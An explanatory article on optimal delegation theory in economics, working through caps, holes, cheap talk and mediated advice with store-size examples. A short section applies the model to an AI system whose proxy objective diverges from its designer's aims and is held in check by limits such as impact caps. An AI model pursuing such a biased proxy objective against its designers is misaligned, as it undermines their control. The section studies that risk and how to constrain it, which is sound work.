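# Optimal delegation and limits on the discretion of misaligned agents, human and AI

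## The delegation problem

Optimal delegation theory is a branch of economics about how much freedom to give someone who knows more than you do and wants something different. Its stock example is a manager. Suppose a retail company plans to open a store in a town that nobody at head office knows well. The regional manager has a good idea of how large a store local demand would support, but he likes running large stores and would always build somewhat bigger than is right for the company. The owner could build a store of average size without using what the manager knows, let him choose and get a store that is too big, or let him choose any size up to a limit.

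Many firms take the last course. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) describes firms in which division managers decide on investment projects below a threshold size and their superiors decide on larger ones. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) points out that regulators do something similar when they set price ceilings for monopolists, as do governments when they agree on maximum tariffs.

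The principal (here, the owner) is the party whose interests the decision should serve and who sets the limits. The agent (the manager) is the better-informed party who chooses within those limits. The state (local demand) is the fact that determines which action is best, and only the agent sees it. The bias is the gap between the action the agent wants and the action the principal would want in the same state. The delegation set is the set of actions from which the principal lets the agent choose, such as "anything up to 3,000 square metres" or "either 1,000 or 3,000 and nothing in between". Discretion is how much choice the set leaves the agent. Under full discretion, the set includes every action the agent might want to take. Under no delegation, it contains a single action, so the agent's information goes unused.

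### The model in symbols

The simplest version of the problem turns demand and store size into numbers. Write θ (theta) for the state and a for the action. The state lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and every value in that range is equally likely, so that θ = 0 stands for the weakest demand the owner thinks possible and θ = 1 for the strongest. Measure store size on a scale such that the best size for the owner in state θ is θ itself. The two parties then have these losses:

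- the principal loses (a − θ)²
- the agent loses (a − θ − b)², where b is a positive number

The owner loses nothing when the store exactly fits demand. Her loss is the same whether the store is too large or too small by a given amount, and doubling the error quadruples the loss. The manager loses nothing when a = θ + b, so b is his bias. If b = 0.1 and a store of size 0.5 would fit demand, he wants one of size 0.6. The bias is the same in every state, and the owner knows its size but doesn't know θ.

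It matters that the manager's wishes move with demand. He wants a bigger store in a strong market than in a weak one, just as she does. Were he to want the largest possible store regardless, he would pick the top item from any list she gave him, and his knowledge would be worth nothing to her. (Some papers let the bias run the other way. In Semenov (2012), *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent*, the principal is the one who wants the higher action, and the natural limit is a floor.)

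### Why pay is left out

If the owner could charge the manager for size, the problem would disappear. Suppose she deducts 2b × a from his pay, with money measured in the same units as his losses. He then minimizes (a − θ − b)² + 2ba. A slight increase in a changes the first term at the rate 2(a − θ − b) and the second at the rate 2b, and these cancel when a = θ. He therefore builds the store she would have built in every state, without her asking about demand. She may have to raise his basic salary to keep him, but the salary does not affect the size he picks.

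A transfer is a payment that depends on what the agent does or reports. Standard delegation theory assumes that there are no transfers, and this assumption matters a great deal. When Foerster and Habermacher (2025) allow the agent to charge a fee or offer the principal a side payment, the principal's decision whether to hand over authority maximises the two parties' joint payoff.

The assumption is easy to accept in some of the theory's applications. A legislature, for example, does not charge a committee for a bad draft. The assumption needs more defence inside firms, which do pay people, but firms tie pay to results less than one might expect. Employment contracts so often specify fixed wages that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses*, called this a puzzle for the theory of their day. Holmström (2016) gives part of the explanation in his Nobel lecture, *Pay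 For Performance and Beyond*: strong rewards tied to a poor measure of performance do harm. The bank Wells Fargo pushed its branch managers hard to meet sales targets, and some of them opened accounts that customers had never asked for. Firms therefore rely on job design, rules and restrictions.

This makes delegation a different problem from the better-known one of hidden effort. In Holmström (1979), *Moral hazard and observability*, the agent privately chooses how hard to work, and the principal sees only the result, which also depends on luck. One of the paper's examples is a repairman whose care determines how long, on average, a machine will run before it breaks down. His employer cannot watch him, so she ties his pay to the running time. Because luck also affects the running time, this exposes him to risk, which he dislikes, and the best contract balances motivating him against limiting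 that risk. In the store case, a fact is hidden from head office, but it can see the agent's action, which is the size of the building. It can therefore forbid certain sizes, and without transfers that is its only tool.

The two problems are related. In Holmström's model, an employee earns a commission and can spend part of the day on private activities. The less precisely the employer can measure the work, the lower the commission she should pay and the more private activities she should forbid. Delegation theory can be read as the study of the extreme case, in which pay provides no incentive and the employer relies entirely on restrictions.

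### Why acting on reports amounts to offering a menu

Restricting the manager's choice to a delegation set is equivalent to having him report what he knows and the owner committing to a formula that sets the store size from his report. This is true even of a well-chosen formula, though the restriction looks cruder.

Suppose the owner announces a rule that the manager will send a report m and she will build a store of size y(m). She can choose any set of allowed reports and any function y. The manager knows the rule, so he can work out the size each report would produce. His loss depends only on the size and the state, not on whether his report is true, and no payment depends on the report. He therefore cares about a report only for the size of store it produces.

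The sizes that the permitted reports can produce form a set, D. By choosing a report, he is choosing a size from D, so he will send the report that leads to the size closest to θ + b. The owner could instead let him choose any size in D without a report, and the store would be the same size in every state.

The argument also runs backwards. Start with any delegation set D. The owner can ask the manager for θ and promise to build whichever size in D lies nearest to θ + b. If he tells the truth he gets his favourite from D, so no lie can do better. In symbols, for the true state θ and any other state θ′ that he might claim,

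(y(θ) − θ − b)² ≤ (y(θ′) − θ − b)².

Economists call this condition incentive compatibility. The revelation principle is the general result that any rule can be replaced by a truthful one. The manager tells the truth here because the owner has already made a concession by building his bias into her response.

An example with b = 0.1 shows how little a clever formula may add. The owner knows that the manager would like 0.1 more than demand warrants, so she asks him for a number between 0 and 1 and promises to build that number minus 0.1. In state 0.5 he wants a store of 0.6, reports 0.7, and gets it. Her correction has achieved nothing there. But reports stop at 1, so no report can produce a store larger than 0.9. Whenever demand is above 0.8, he reports 1 and has to settle for 0.9. The formula was meant to undo exaggeration, and all it does is impose a cap: an upper limit on the action, with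 everything below it allowed. (A cap turns out to be a good thing for her to have, though she could have announced it directly.)

Holmström encountered this behaviour before he was an economist. As a 23-year-old planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, he toured the factories to collect data for a model that would advise top management on where to invest. The people supplying the data understood that choosing which numbers to report was in effect choosing among the model's possible recommendations, so they wanted to know which numbers would get their own factory the money.

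The equivalence holds for rules without randomness. An owner could also respond to a report by tossing a coin to choose between a store of size 0.4 and one of size 0.8. The manager's expected loss is then his loss from the average size, 0.6, plus the variance, 0.04, and no single size gives him the same loss in every state. Kleiner allows for such rules. The variance reduces the manager's payoff rather like a fine that goes to nobody, so a principal who can randomise has somewhat more options than one who can only list permitted actions.

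### What commitment adds

All of this assumes that the owner keeps her word, and she will often be tempted not to. Suppose she has given the manager full discretion and he asks for 0.6. She knows that b = 0.1, infers that demand is 0.5, and would now rather build 0.5. If he expects her to overrule him, he will ask for something else, and she can no longer infer demand by subtracting b from his request. Alonso and Matouschek describe delegated decision rights as "loaned, not owned", a phrase they borrow from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy.

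In 1982, Crawford and Sobel analyzed the case where the principal cannot commit at all. The agent's report is then cheap talk, meaning that it affects payoffs only through the principal's response, and she responds however suits her best. In their model, the agent can convey only which of several intervals the state lies in. If the agent is biased towards large projects, the intervals widen as the state rises, because a claim of strong demand is less believable from someone who likes big stores.

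With b = 0.1 and all states equally likely, the manager can convey at most two messages, that demand is below 0.3 or that it is above. The owner responds with the midpoint of each interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A manager who sees demand of exactly 0.3 wants a store of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the dividing line holds. The owner's average loss is about 0.031. If she had committed to building whatever he asked for, every store would have been 0.1 too large and her loss would have been 0.1², or 0.010. Giving up the right to act on what she learns therefore cuts her loss by about two-thirds. Dessein showed in 2002, as Alonso and Matouschek report, that for many distributions of the state a principal does better by committing to full discretion than by making no commitment.

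An owner might bind herself by contract, company statute or reputation. Alonso and Matouschek study reputation. Their principal deals with one manager after another, and if she breaks a promise to one, she loses the trust of those who come later. How much she can credibly promise therefore depends on how much she cares about the future. The standard model assumes that she can commit perfectly.

### Where the theory comes from

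Delegation theory goes back to Holmström's 1977 Stanford dissertation, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*. The dissertation also dealt with hidden effort, which the economist James Mirrlees and others had already studied, and the 1979 paper on the repairman drew on its fourth chapter. Holmström's work on delegation circulated in 1980 as a discussion paper, *On The Theory of Delegation*, and was published in 1984. He stated the problem generally and proved that a best delegation set exists, but he did not work out what it looks like, and he considered only sets without holes.

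Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, solved for the best rule when all states are equally likely and preferences take particular forms. They also found that when the two parties disagree enough, introducing communication helps the decision maker and hurts the informed party, whether or not the decision maker can commit, so an agent may prefer not to be consulted. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterised the optimal delegation set and gave conditions under which it is a single interval. They applied the result to the regulation of a monopolist with private information and to the design of legislative rules.

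### An AI system as the agent

The mathematics does not require the agent to be a person. The agent only has to observe something the principal does not and choose the permitted action that ranks highest under its own objective. An AI system with a proxy objective, one that only partly matches its designer's aims, can therefore be the agent. Holmström describes a similar mismatch with a human agent. The principal values only the main task, but the performance measure adds up effort on that task and on a worthless second one, so an agent rewarded on the measure does some of both. If the AI system's objective takes the place of the performance measure, the gap between what the system selects and what the designer would have selected plays the part of b. The designer cannot use a wage to influence a system whose objective does not depend on money, but can still limit what the system may do,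 for example by capping its impact. The analogy is weakest for b itself, because the store owner knows its exact value and the designer of an AI system cannot simply look it up.

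## Why a limit can beat both full freedom and none

Suppose again that demand θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the manager always wants a store that is too large by b. If the owner lets him build what he likes, she loses b² every time. If she fixes the size without consulting him, her best choice is 0.5, the average demand, and her expected loss is the variance of demand, which is 1/12 or about 0.083. Full discretion is therefore better for her than a fixed size when b² is below 1/12, that is, when b is below about 0.289. But for any positive b below 1/2, the right cap on size gives her a smaller expected loss than either.

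### Deriving the best cap

Let the owner forbid stores larger than c. The manager builds θ + b if that is no larger than c, and otherwise he builds c. The cap therefore binds whenever θ is above c − b, and the owner's expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from θ = c − b to θ = 1,

which works out as

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3.

The first term covers the states in which the manager gets his way. They have probability c − b, and each costs her b². The second covers the states in which he has to settle for c. The slope of L with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. Below that point a higher cap reduces her loss. Above it a higher cap increases her loss, until c reaches 1 + b and the manager never wants anything the cap forbids. The best cap is therefore 1 − b, and putting it into the formula gives

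L(1 − b) = b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

With b = 0.2, the best cap is 0.8. The owner's average loss is 0.029 with this cap, 0.040 under full discretion, and 0.083 under no delegation. When demand is below 0.6, the manager builds 0.2 too much, as he would without the cap. When demand is 0.6 or higher, he builds 0.8, which is 0.2 too much if demand is 0.6, exactly right if it is 0.8, and 0.2 too little if it is 1. The error is never larger than the 0.2 he would always overbuild under full discretion. The cap therefore never leaves the owner worse off than full discretion, and it leaves her better off when demand is between 0.6 and 1.

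With b = 0.3, the owner's loss is 0.090 under full discretion, 0.083 under no delegation, and 0.054 under a cap of 0.7. If she considered only the first two options, she would choose no delegation and make no use of the manager's knowledge. He is too biased for her to trust him with every decision, but she can still trust him to choose among small stores, and under the cap he gets the size he wants whenever demand is below 0.4.

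### The averaging rule

The best cap equals the average demand in the markets where it binds. The manager builds the same size in all of those markets, so the owner is choosing one size for the group, and with squared losses the best single size is the group's average demand. If average demand in the capped markets were above the cap, the owner would gain by raising it. A cap of 1 − b binds when demand is between 1 − 2b and 1, and the midpoint of that range is 1 − b.

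Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, state the rule for a wider class of models, in which some states may be likelier than others and the bias may vary with the state. In the case of a constant bias and squared losses, the cap starts to bind at the state t that solves

t + b = E[θ | θ ≥ t],

where the right-hand side is the average state among those at or above t.

The owner who subtracted a bias of 0.1 from the manager's reports thereby capped him at 0.9, which is the best cap under this rule.

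An imperfect cap can still be useful. An owner who forbids only sizes above 1, which are too large in every possible state, loses b² − (2/3)b³, so she gets half the benefit of the best cap. Setting the cap too low is more dangerous. At c = 1 − 2b her loss is b² again, and any tighter cap is worse for her than no cap. Liang (2013), in *Optimal Delegation via a Strategic Intermediary*, analyses a situation where this could easily happen. The principal must go through an intermediary, who knows no more than she does and sets limits of his own. For example, a finance director might want every store to be 0.1 smaller than the owner would. If the manager's bias is 0.2, the director applies the averaging rule to his own preferences and sets a cap of 0.6. The owner then loses 0.040, the same as with no cap.

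### Why the smaller stores stay too large

The best cap does not shrink stores in weak markets, where every store is still too large by b. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, prove that this simple cap is still the best rule in this model even when the principal can commit to any response to the agent's report, including a random one.

To illustrate their argument with numbers, suppose b = 0.2 and the owner tries to reduce the average store size by 0.05 whenever demand is below 0.3. The manager can defeat this by overstating demand a little, so she has to make higher reports less attractive to him. She cannot charge him for them, but she can respond by choosing the store size at random, and the variance works like a fine. The randomness has to increase with the report, and it can't then drop above 0.3, or a manager who saw demand of just under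 0.3 would report slightly more to escape it. The random sizes therefore lower her payoff in strong markets too, where she wasn't trying to change anything. Reducing the average size raises her payoff by about 0.005, while the randomness lowers it by at least 0.025.

When b exceeds 1/2, the owner's best rule is to build 0.5 whatever the manager reports. The manager still knows the state, and what he wants still changes with it, but any rule that used his knowledge would hurt the owner more than it helped.

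### Bias, uncertainty and the ally principle

The best cap falls as the bias rises, and the range of states in which the manager gets his way shrinks twice as fast. He gets his way in 80 per cent of cases at a bias of 0.1, 60 per cent at 0.2, 40 per cent at 0.3, and never at 0.5. This is an instance of the ally principle, that a principal gives more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to her own. Ball and Gao find that the cap also falls with the bias in their more general model.

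The right amount of discretion also depends on how much the owner has to learn. If demand is uniform between 0 and w, a larger w means that head office knows less about the town. A fixed size now loses w²/12, the best cap is w − b, and the manager gets his way in a share 1 − 2b/w of cases. With a bias of 0.3, that share is 40 per cent if w = 1 and 70 per cent if w = 2. If w = 0.6, it is zero, and the owner should decide alone. The manager's discretion should therefore depend on the size of his bias relative to her uncertainty. A manager with a bias of 0.3 in a town that head office hardly knows (w = 2) should have far more freedom than one with a bias of 0.2 in a town it knows fairly well (w = 0.5), who should get his way only 20 per cent of the time.

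Both of these regularities have exceptions. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, replace the continuous range of states with a finite list. They show that for intermediate biases the ally principle fails when the bias changes only slightly, and that greater uncertainty need not bring more discretion. As the list of states grows, the best delegation sets approach those of the continuous model, so these exceptions matter most where the agent distinguishes only a few possibilities.

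Ball and Gao give a more surprising exception to a closely related claim, that a principal should always want the least biased agent she can find. In their model the agent starts out ignorant and has to work to learn the state. An unbiased manager who skips the market research will build the store that the owner would have built in ignorance. She can punish his laziness by forbidding that size, but she likes that size, so forbidding it hurts her too. A slightly biased manager falls back on a somewhat larger store, which she can forbid with less harm to herself. This makes him the better choice when the effort that research requires falls within a certain range. When the agent already has his information, as in the rest of this section, she always wants the bias to be as small as possible.

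### When no cap helps

There may not always be a limit that works better than full freedom. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek find that complete delegation is never optimal for a wide range of probability distributions over the states. But their states lie between 0 and 1, and the result depends on there being a highest state. If no market can justify a store larger than 1, the owner loses nothing by forbidding larger stores. Without a highest state, any cap will sometimes forbid the store she needs.

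Suppose that demand follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so most towns have modest demand, a few have a great deal, and there is no upper limit. Among towns with demand above any threshold t, average demand is t + m. A cap of c binds in towns where demand exceeds c − b, so average demand in those towns is c − b + m. If b is smaller than m, this average exceeds c for every c, and by the averaging rule the owner should always raise the cap further.

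The size of the damage is easy to calculate. In a capped town, demand exceeds the threshold by some amount X with mean m, and the store misses the right size by b − X. The expected square of that error is b² − 2bm + 2m², while without the cap it would have been b². Each time the cap binds, then, it changes her expected loss by

2m(m − b).

The cap binds with probability e^(−(c − b)/m), so her total expected loss is

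L(c) = b² + 2m(m − b) e^(−(c − b)/m), for any cap c of at least b.

If b is below m, the second term is positive and every such cap does harm. Lower caps are no better, because the manager then builds the same size everywhere, and even the best single size, m, loses m². So full discretion is best. If b is above m, the second term is negative and the owner wants the cap to bind as often as possible, so she fixes a single store size, m, and loses m². Adding any larger size as a separate option would hurt her, because the manager would choose it too often. At b = m she is indifferent between full discretion and a fixed size. Limited discretion is therefore never strictly better than both extremes, whereas in the uniform case it was for every positive bias below 1/2.

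Let m = 0.5, so that average demand is the same as before, and let b = 0.2. Full discretion produces a loss of 0.040, and the best fixed size produces a loss of 0.25. The cap of 0.8, which was ideal when demand was uniform, now produces a loss of 0.130, more than three times the loss without a cap. Even a cap of 2, which binds in fewer than 3 per cent of towns, raises the owner's loss by a fifth.

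In this example, a binding cap brings the store closer to the right size whenever demand is less than 2b above the threshold, which is the case in 55 per cent of the capped towns. An owner who reviewed the towns one by one would therefore see the cap help more often than not. But because losses are squared, the harm in the few towns where demand is far above what the cap allows for outweighs the benefit in the rest. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the average excess over the threshold grows as the cap rises, so a high enough cap is worse than none however biased the manager is.

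If demand has an upper limit, a cap helps, but the gain may be very small. If demand in the example cannot exceed 5, the best cap is about 4.7, and it binds in fewer than one town in ten thousand. Ball and Gao's conditions cover this case. They require that the probability density f of the state does not fall too steeply, which for a constant bias b means f′/f > −1/b. An exponential density has f′/f = −1/m, so it meets the condition when b is below m, and the best delegation set is then still a cap.

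### Asking for advice instead

The owner could also ask the manager for advice and then decide for herself. Crawford and Sobel analysed this kind of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the uniform model with b = 0.2, the manager can credibly say only whether demand is below or above 0.1, and the owner responds with a store of 0.05 or 0.55. Her expected loss is about 0.061, which is about 1.5 times her loss under full discretion and twice her loss under the best cap. Once b reaches 1/4, the manager can't credibly tell her anything about demand.

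Keeping the decision is again worse than letting the manager have his way, as it was with a bias of 0.1. In general, if he can convey N different messages, her loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

With two or more messages, the second term alone is at least b², so full discretion always beats informative advice here. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concludes more generally that a principal prefers handing over control to asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the uniform model, the dividing line is a bias of 0.289, above which she would rather ignore the manager than let him decide. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

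Advice improves if it passes through a neutral mediator who sometimes misreports it. Goltsman and colleagues work out the best way to do this. With b = 0.2, the manager tells the mediator whether demand is below or above 0.2. If it is below, the mediator recommends a store of size 0.2. If it is above, he recommends 0.6 fifteen times out of sixteen, and 0.2 otherwise. The occasional false recommendation makes the manager less tempted to exaggerate. The owner is willing to follow each recommendation because it equals the average demand in the cases where the mediator makes it. Her loss falls from 0.061 to 0.053.

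In general the best mediated advice loses b(1 − b)/3, which is less than the b² lost under full discretion once b is above 1/4. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* similarly argues against Dessein that, for some range of biases, a minister does better with advice filtered by a biased senior official than by delegating.

| Bias | Full discretion | No delegation | Direct advice | Mediated advice | Best cap |
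|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.075 |

The cap gives the owner the smallest loss in every row. It must do at least as well as mediated advice, because an owner who can commit could always commit to following the mediator. Advice is useful in practice because it requires no such commitment.

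The right to decide may also matter less than it seems. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, both the principal and the agent must work to find out which projects are good. A principal who has learned nothing approves whatever an informed agent proposes, for fear of picking something worse, so the agent has real authority even though she could overrule him. If she also gives up formal authority, he works harder to gather information because she can no longer override him, but she loses control in the cases where she would have known better. Aghion and Tirole conclude that she should keep the decisions she is already well informed about. In the store example, freedom does not produce this extra information, because the manager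 knows the state of demand however little discretion he has.

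## What shape the delegation set should take

A cap is a special case of interval delegation, in which the owner sets a floor, a cap or both and allows everything within those limits. She could also leave a hole, for example by permitting stores of up to 0.5 and stores of 0.7 or more, but none in between. A hole never helps her in the uniform model with a constant bias, but it sometimes does in other models, and economists have worked out fairly exactly when.

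### When an interval is best

Suppose the manager's bias is 0.1 and the owner forbids all sizes between 0.5 and 0.7. If demand is between 0.4 and 0.5, he would have built a little more than 0.5 and now builds 0.5, which is closer to what she wants. If demand is between 0.5 and 0.6, he rounds up to 0.7, which is further from what she wants. When the two groups of towns are equally common, the average size stays the same but the stores fit demand less closely, so the owner is worse off. In the uniform model, a gap of width h in the allowed sizes adds h³/12 to her expected loss.

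The hole can help if the first group is much more common. Suppose three-quarters of towns have demand below 0.5 and one quarter above it, with demand spread evenly within each half. The hole now reduces her expected loss by 0.0010 in the first group and increases it by 0.0007 in the second. Her total expected loss falls slightly, from 0.0093 with the best cap alone to 0.0090 with the cap and the hole.

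For a constant bias b and squared losses, narrow holes therefore do no good as long as larger states do not become rarer too quickly. This is essentially Ball and Gao's condition on the density f, which can also be written as

f(θ) + b f′(θ) ≥ 0.

The first term reflects the poorer fit that a hole causes, and the second reflects the difference between the number of towns that round down and the number that round up. Martimort and Semenov gave a sufficient condition on the distribution for this case in 2006. An exponential distribution with a mean below b violates the inequality everywhere, so every hole helps and the owner is left with a single size.

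She must also check whether adding an isolated option above the cap would help her. With uniform demand and b = 0.2, the best cap is 0.8. If she also permitted a store of size 1, the manager would choose it whenever demand exceeded 0.7, because he would then want a store larger than 0.9, the midpoint between 0.8 and 1. Average demand in those towns is 0.85, which is closer to 0.8 than to 1, so the extra option would hurt her. With squared losses, an isolated option helps only if the average right size in the towns where he would choose it is above the midpoint between it and the cap.

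Alonso and Matouschek found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient when losses are squared and the bias may vary with the state. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, derive them as a special case of a more general result. Label each state by x, the action the agent wants in it. Let p(x) be the action the principal wants in the same state, so that x − p(x) is the bias, and let G and g be the distribution and density of x. A cap of c with no floor is then best if and only if

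- G(x) + (x − p(x)) g(x) never decreases over the range where the agent gets his way;
- x ≥ E[p | the agent wants at least x] for every x above c, with equality at c;
- in the lowest state, the principal does not want a higher action than the agent does.

The first condition rules out holes. The second rules out isolated options above the cap, and when it holds with equality at c, it is the averaging rule. The third ensures that a floor would not help. Sets with a floor must meet mirror-image conditions at the bottom. Alonso and Matouschek show that an interval is best whenever the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

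Amador and Bagwell drop the assumption of squared losses. What matters then is how sharply each party's payoff curves, that is, how quickly further errors become more costly. A hole makes the action more variable, and if the principal's payoff curves only slightly, she minds this less. Let κ be the smallest ratio of her curvature to the agent's. The condition that rules out holes becomes that

κF(θ) − W′(θ) f(θ)

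never decreases where the agent gets his way. Here F is the probability that the state is at most θ, and W′(θ) is the rate at which the principal's payoff changes if the action rises slightly above the agent's favourite. It is negative when he already wants too much. With squared losses and a constant bias, this reduces to the inequality above. A lower κ makes the condition harder to meet.

They also give a version that is easier to check, for cases where the difference between the two parties' payoffs depends only on the action and always makes the agent want a higher action than the principal does. A cap is then best if higher states are at least as likely as lower ones, the agent's payoff is never more than twice as curved as the principal's, and some cap inside the range satisfies the averaging rule.

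Amador and Bagwell apply their analysis to trade agreements. A government privately learns how hard its domestic industry is pressing for protection and then chooses a tariff, which harms the other country. Members of the World Trade Organization negotiate maximum tariffs and often charge less, just as a manager under a cap often builds a smaller store than the cap allows. The gap between the maximum and actual tariffs is large. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate by Bouet and Laborde that world trade would fall by 9.9 per cent if the major economies raised their tariffs to the agreed limits.

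### Agents who respond too little

The case for holes is stronger when the manager adjusts too little to what he sees. Suppose that demand is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a cautious manager wants a store of size 1/3 when demand is 0 and 2/3 when it is 1, with the size rising linearly in between. He chooses the right size for an average market, but builds too much in weak markets and too little in strong ones.

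Under full discretion, the owner's expected loss is 0.037. If she permits only two sizes, 0.25 and 0.75, her loss falls to 0.021. The manager likes neither much, but he prefers 0.25 whenever demand is below one half and 0.75 whenever it is above. If she also permitted 0.5, he would choose it whenever demand was between 0.125 and 0.875, and her loss would rise to 0.044, more than under full discretion.

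With only two sizes to choose from, the manager's caution doesn't affect his choice. Even if his preferred size moved by only a tenth as much as demand, he would still choose 0.25 in the weaker half of markets and 0.75 in the stronger half. Under full discretion, her loss grows with his caution. If his preferred size moved by two-thirds as much as demand, her loss under full discretion would be only 0.009, and the two-size menu would be a mistake. The menu is better for her only if his preferred size moves by less than half as much as demand. At exactly half, her loss is 0.021 under both arrangements.

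Melumad and Shibano solved this case for uniform states and squared losses. If, as the state changes, the principal's favourite action moves more than twice as fast as the agent's, and the two cross within the range of states, the best set has just two actions, both more extreme than any the agent would choose freely. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) derives this result from a theorem that also covers sets with several holes.

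One of their examples combines a hole with some freedom on either side. The agent's favourite action equals the state, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The principal wants 0 in any state below 3/8 and 1 in any state above 5/8, and her favourite rises steadily in between. The best set permits only actions up to about 0.07 and actions from about 0.93 upwards. The agent picks 0.07 in every state from 0.07 to one half. The principal wants 0 in most of those states and up to 0.5 in the rest, which averages to about 0.07. In states below 0.07 he picks something smaller, which is closer to the 0 she wants, so she has no reason to forbid it. The upper half is a mirror image. By repeating this pattern along a longer scale, Amador and colleagues construct cases in which the best set has any number of holes.

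### Agents who have to find out

Holes in the delegation set can also encourage the agent to acquire information when doing so takes effort. Szalay (2005) studied an unbiased agent who can raise his chance of learning the state by working harder. Under certain conditions, the best set has a hole around the action that both parties would choose if they didn't know the state.

An unbiased manager who does no research builds a store of size 0.5 and expects to lose 0.083. If research always reveals demand, it is worth 0.083 to him, so he will skip it if it costs 0.09 in the same units. Now suppose the owner forbids sizes between 0.4 and 0.6. An uninformed manager has to build at 0.4 or 0.6 and expects to lose 0.093. An informed manager loses only 0.0007 on average, because demand falls in the gap in one town in five and his error there is at most 0.1. Research is now worth more than it costs,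 so the manager does it, and the owner's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.0007.

Ball and Gao add a bias towards high actions, and in their model research can fail. If the bias is small, the best set has a cap on high actions and a gap around the action the agent would choose if he learned nothing. The cap limits the effect of his bias when he learns that the state is high, and the gap makes him worse off if he learns nothing. With a larger bias, the cap may already exclude the action he would choose if he learned nothing, and the best set is then an ordinary interval.

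If research is very costly, the best delegation set can be an interval plus one isolated action that both parties consider too high in every state. The agent picks this action only when he learns that the state is so high that the top of the interval would suit him even less. Having the option makes knowing the state more valuable to him, so he does more research, and the benefit of this extra work can outweigh the harm done when he picks the action.

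The store example also shows how much bias the owner may want in a manager who has to do research. Suppose the owner forbids sizes within h of 0.5 + b, the size the manager would build without learning demand, and, for simplicity, sets no cap. A gap of the same width gives a biased and an unbiased manager the same reward for learning demand, so both learn it with the same probability, e.

When research fails, the unbiased manager builds 0.5 − h or 0.5 + h, and either adds h² to the owner's loss. The biased manager can build 0.5 + b − h, which adds only (h − b)². (He is indifferent between the two ends of the gap, but she can settle the matter by raising the upper end slightly.) When research succeeds, his bias costs her b². Compared with having an unbiased manager, her expected loss therefore changes by

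b² − 2bh(1 − e).

This is negative for any positive b below 2h(1 − e). If h is 0.1 and research succeeds half the time, she prefers any positive bias below 0.1 to none, and a bias of 0.05 is best for her. The argument depends on her wanting a gap. If the manager would do enough research without one, h is zero and any bias hurts her.

A gap in the delegation set can help even when the agent's effort is not a factor. In a model by Semenov (2018), which Ball and Gao describe, the agent knows the state with a fixed probability. The best set still has a gap around the action he prefers when he doesn't know the state, because the gap pushes him towards a less biased action in that case.

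Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon (2024), in *Delegation with Endogenous States*, consider effort that changes the state itself. Their agent always learns the state and agrees with the principal about what to do in it, but he dislikes the work that makes good states likely. For example, a manager might look for customers before deciding how many people a new branch should employ. If harder work tends to bring in more customers, the best delegation set has a minimum number of staff, because a lazy manager would then run a large branch with few sales. If harder work makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, as when an official designs a project from scratch instead of adapting an old one, the best set has a gap in the middle. The official may spend a lot or nothing, but not the moderate sum that would suit a safe project.

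Gerardi and colleagues find that a principal who wants the agent to work harder may have to give him more freedom, because effort changes which actions the agent is likely to need.

### Several decisions under one limit

A manager who makes decisions for many stores could face a separate cap on each. Kleiner studies delegation with several decisions at once and extends the interval conditions to convex sets, which contain every mixture of any two permitted plans. He also shows that a principal can gain by linking unrelated decisions.

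Suppose that 100 towns have independent, uniform demand and the manager wants every store to be 0.2 too large. If the owner caps each store at 0.8, her average loss is 0.029 per store. If she instead caps the total size of all the stores at 50, which is total expected demand, the manager will almost always want more than the cap allows. With squared losses, he cuts every store by the same amount from the size he wants, so the differences between his stores match the differences in demand. The only remaining error is the gap between actual and expected average demand, and the owner's loss falls to about 0.0008 per store.

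This works so well because the bias is constant. The manager exaggerates every town equally, so he has no reason to favour one over another when space runs short. Frankel (2016), whose results Kleiner summarises, found that a limit of this kind is exactly optimal for independent decisions with the same normal distribution. Without normality, the principal's payoff still approaches what she would get with full information as the number of decisions grows.

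### Choosing among separate options

Many decisions are choices among options with no natural order from small to large. In Armstrong and Vickers (2010), only the agent knows which projects are available, and he can carry out an available project only if the principal has permitted it. Otherwise the status quo continues. The principal must therefore decide which projects to permit without knowing which will be available.

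The principal may want to forbid a project that would benefit her company. Suppose project A is worth 4 to the company and project B is worth 1, each is available half the time independently of the other, and the manager prefers B. If she permits both, he chooses B whenever he can, and the company's expected gain is 1.5. If she permits only A, it is 2. By forbidding B, the company loses 1 when only B is available but gains 3 when both are. With these values, the ban is better for the company whenever A is available more than a quarter of the time.

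Khodabakhsh, Liu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Delegation*, study how hard it is to find the best list when states and actions can take any form. Each party's payoffs are given in a table with one entry for each action in each state. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm, no fast algorithm can even guarantee an approximation within a factor smaller than the number of actions or the number of states, whichever is less.

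One approach splits payoffs into a shared value V and a distortion D, so that the principal gets V − D and the agent gets V + D. If the shared value of each action is the same in every state and only the distortion varies, the principal should choose one action without consulting the agent.

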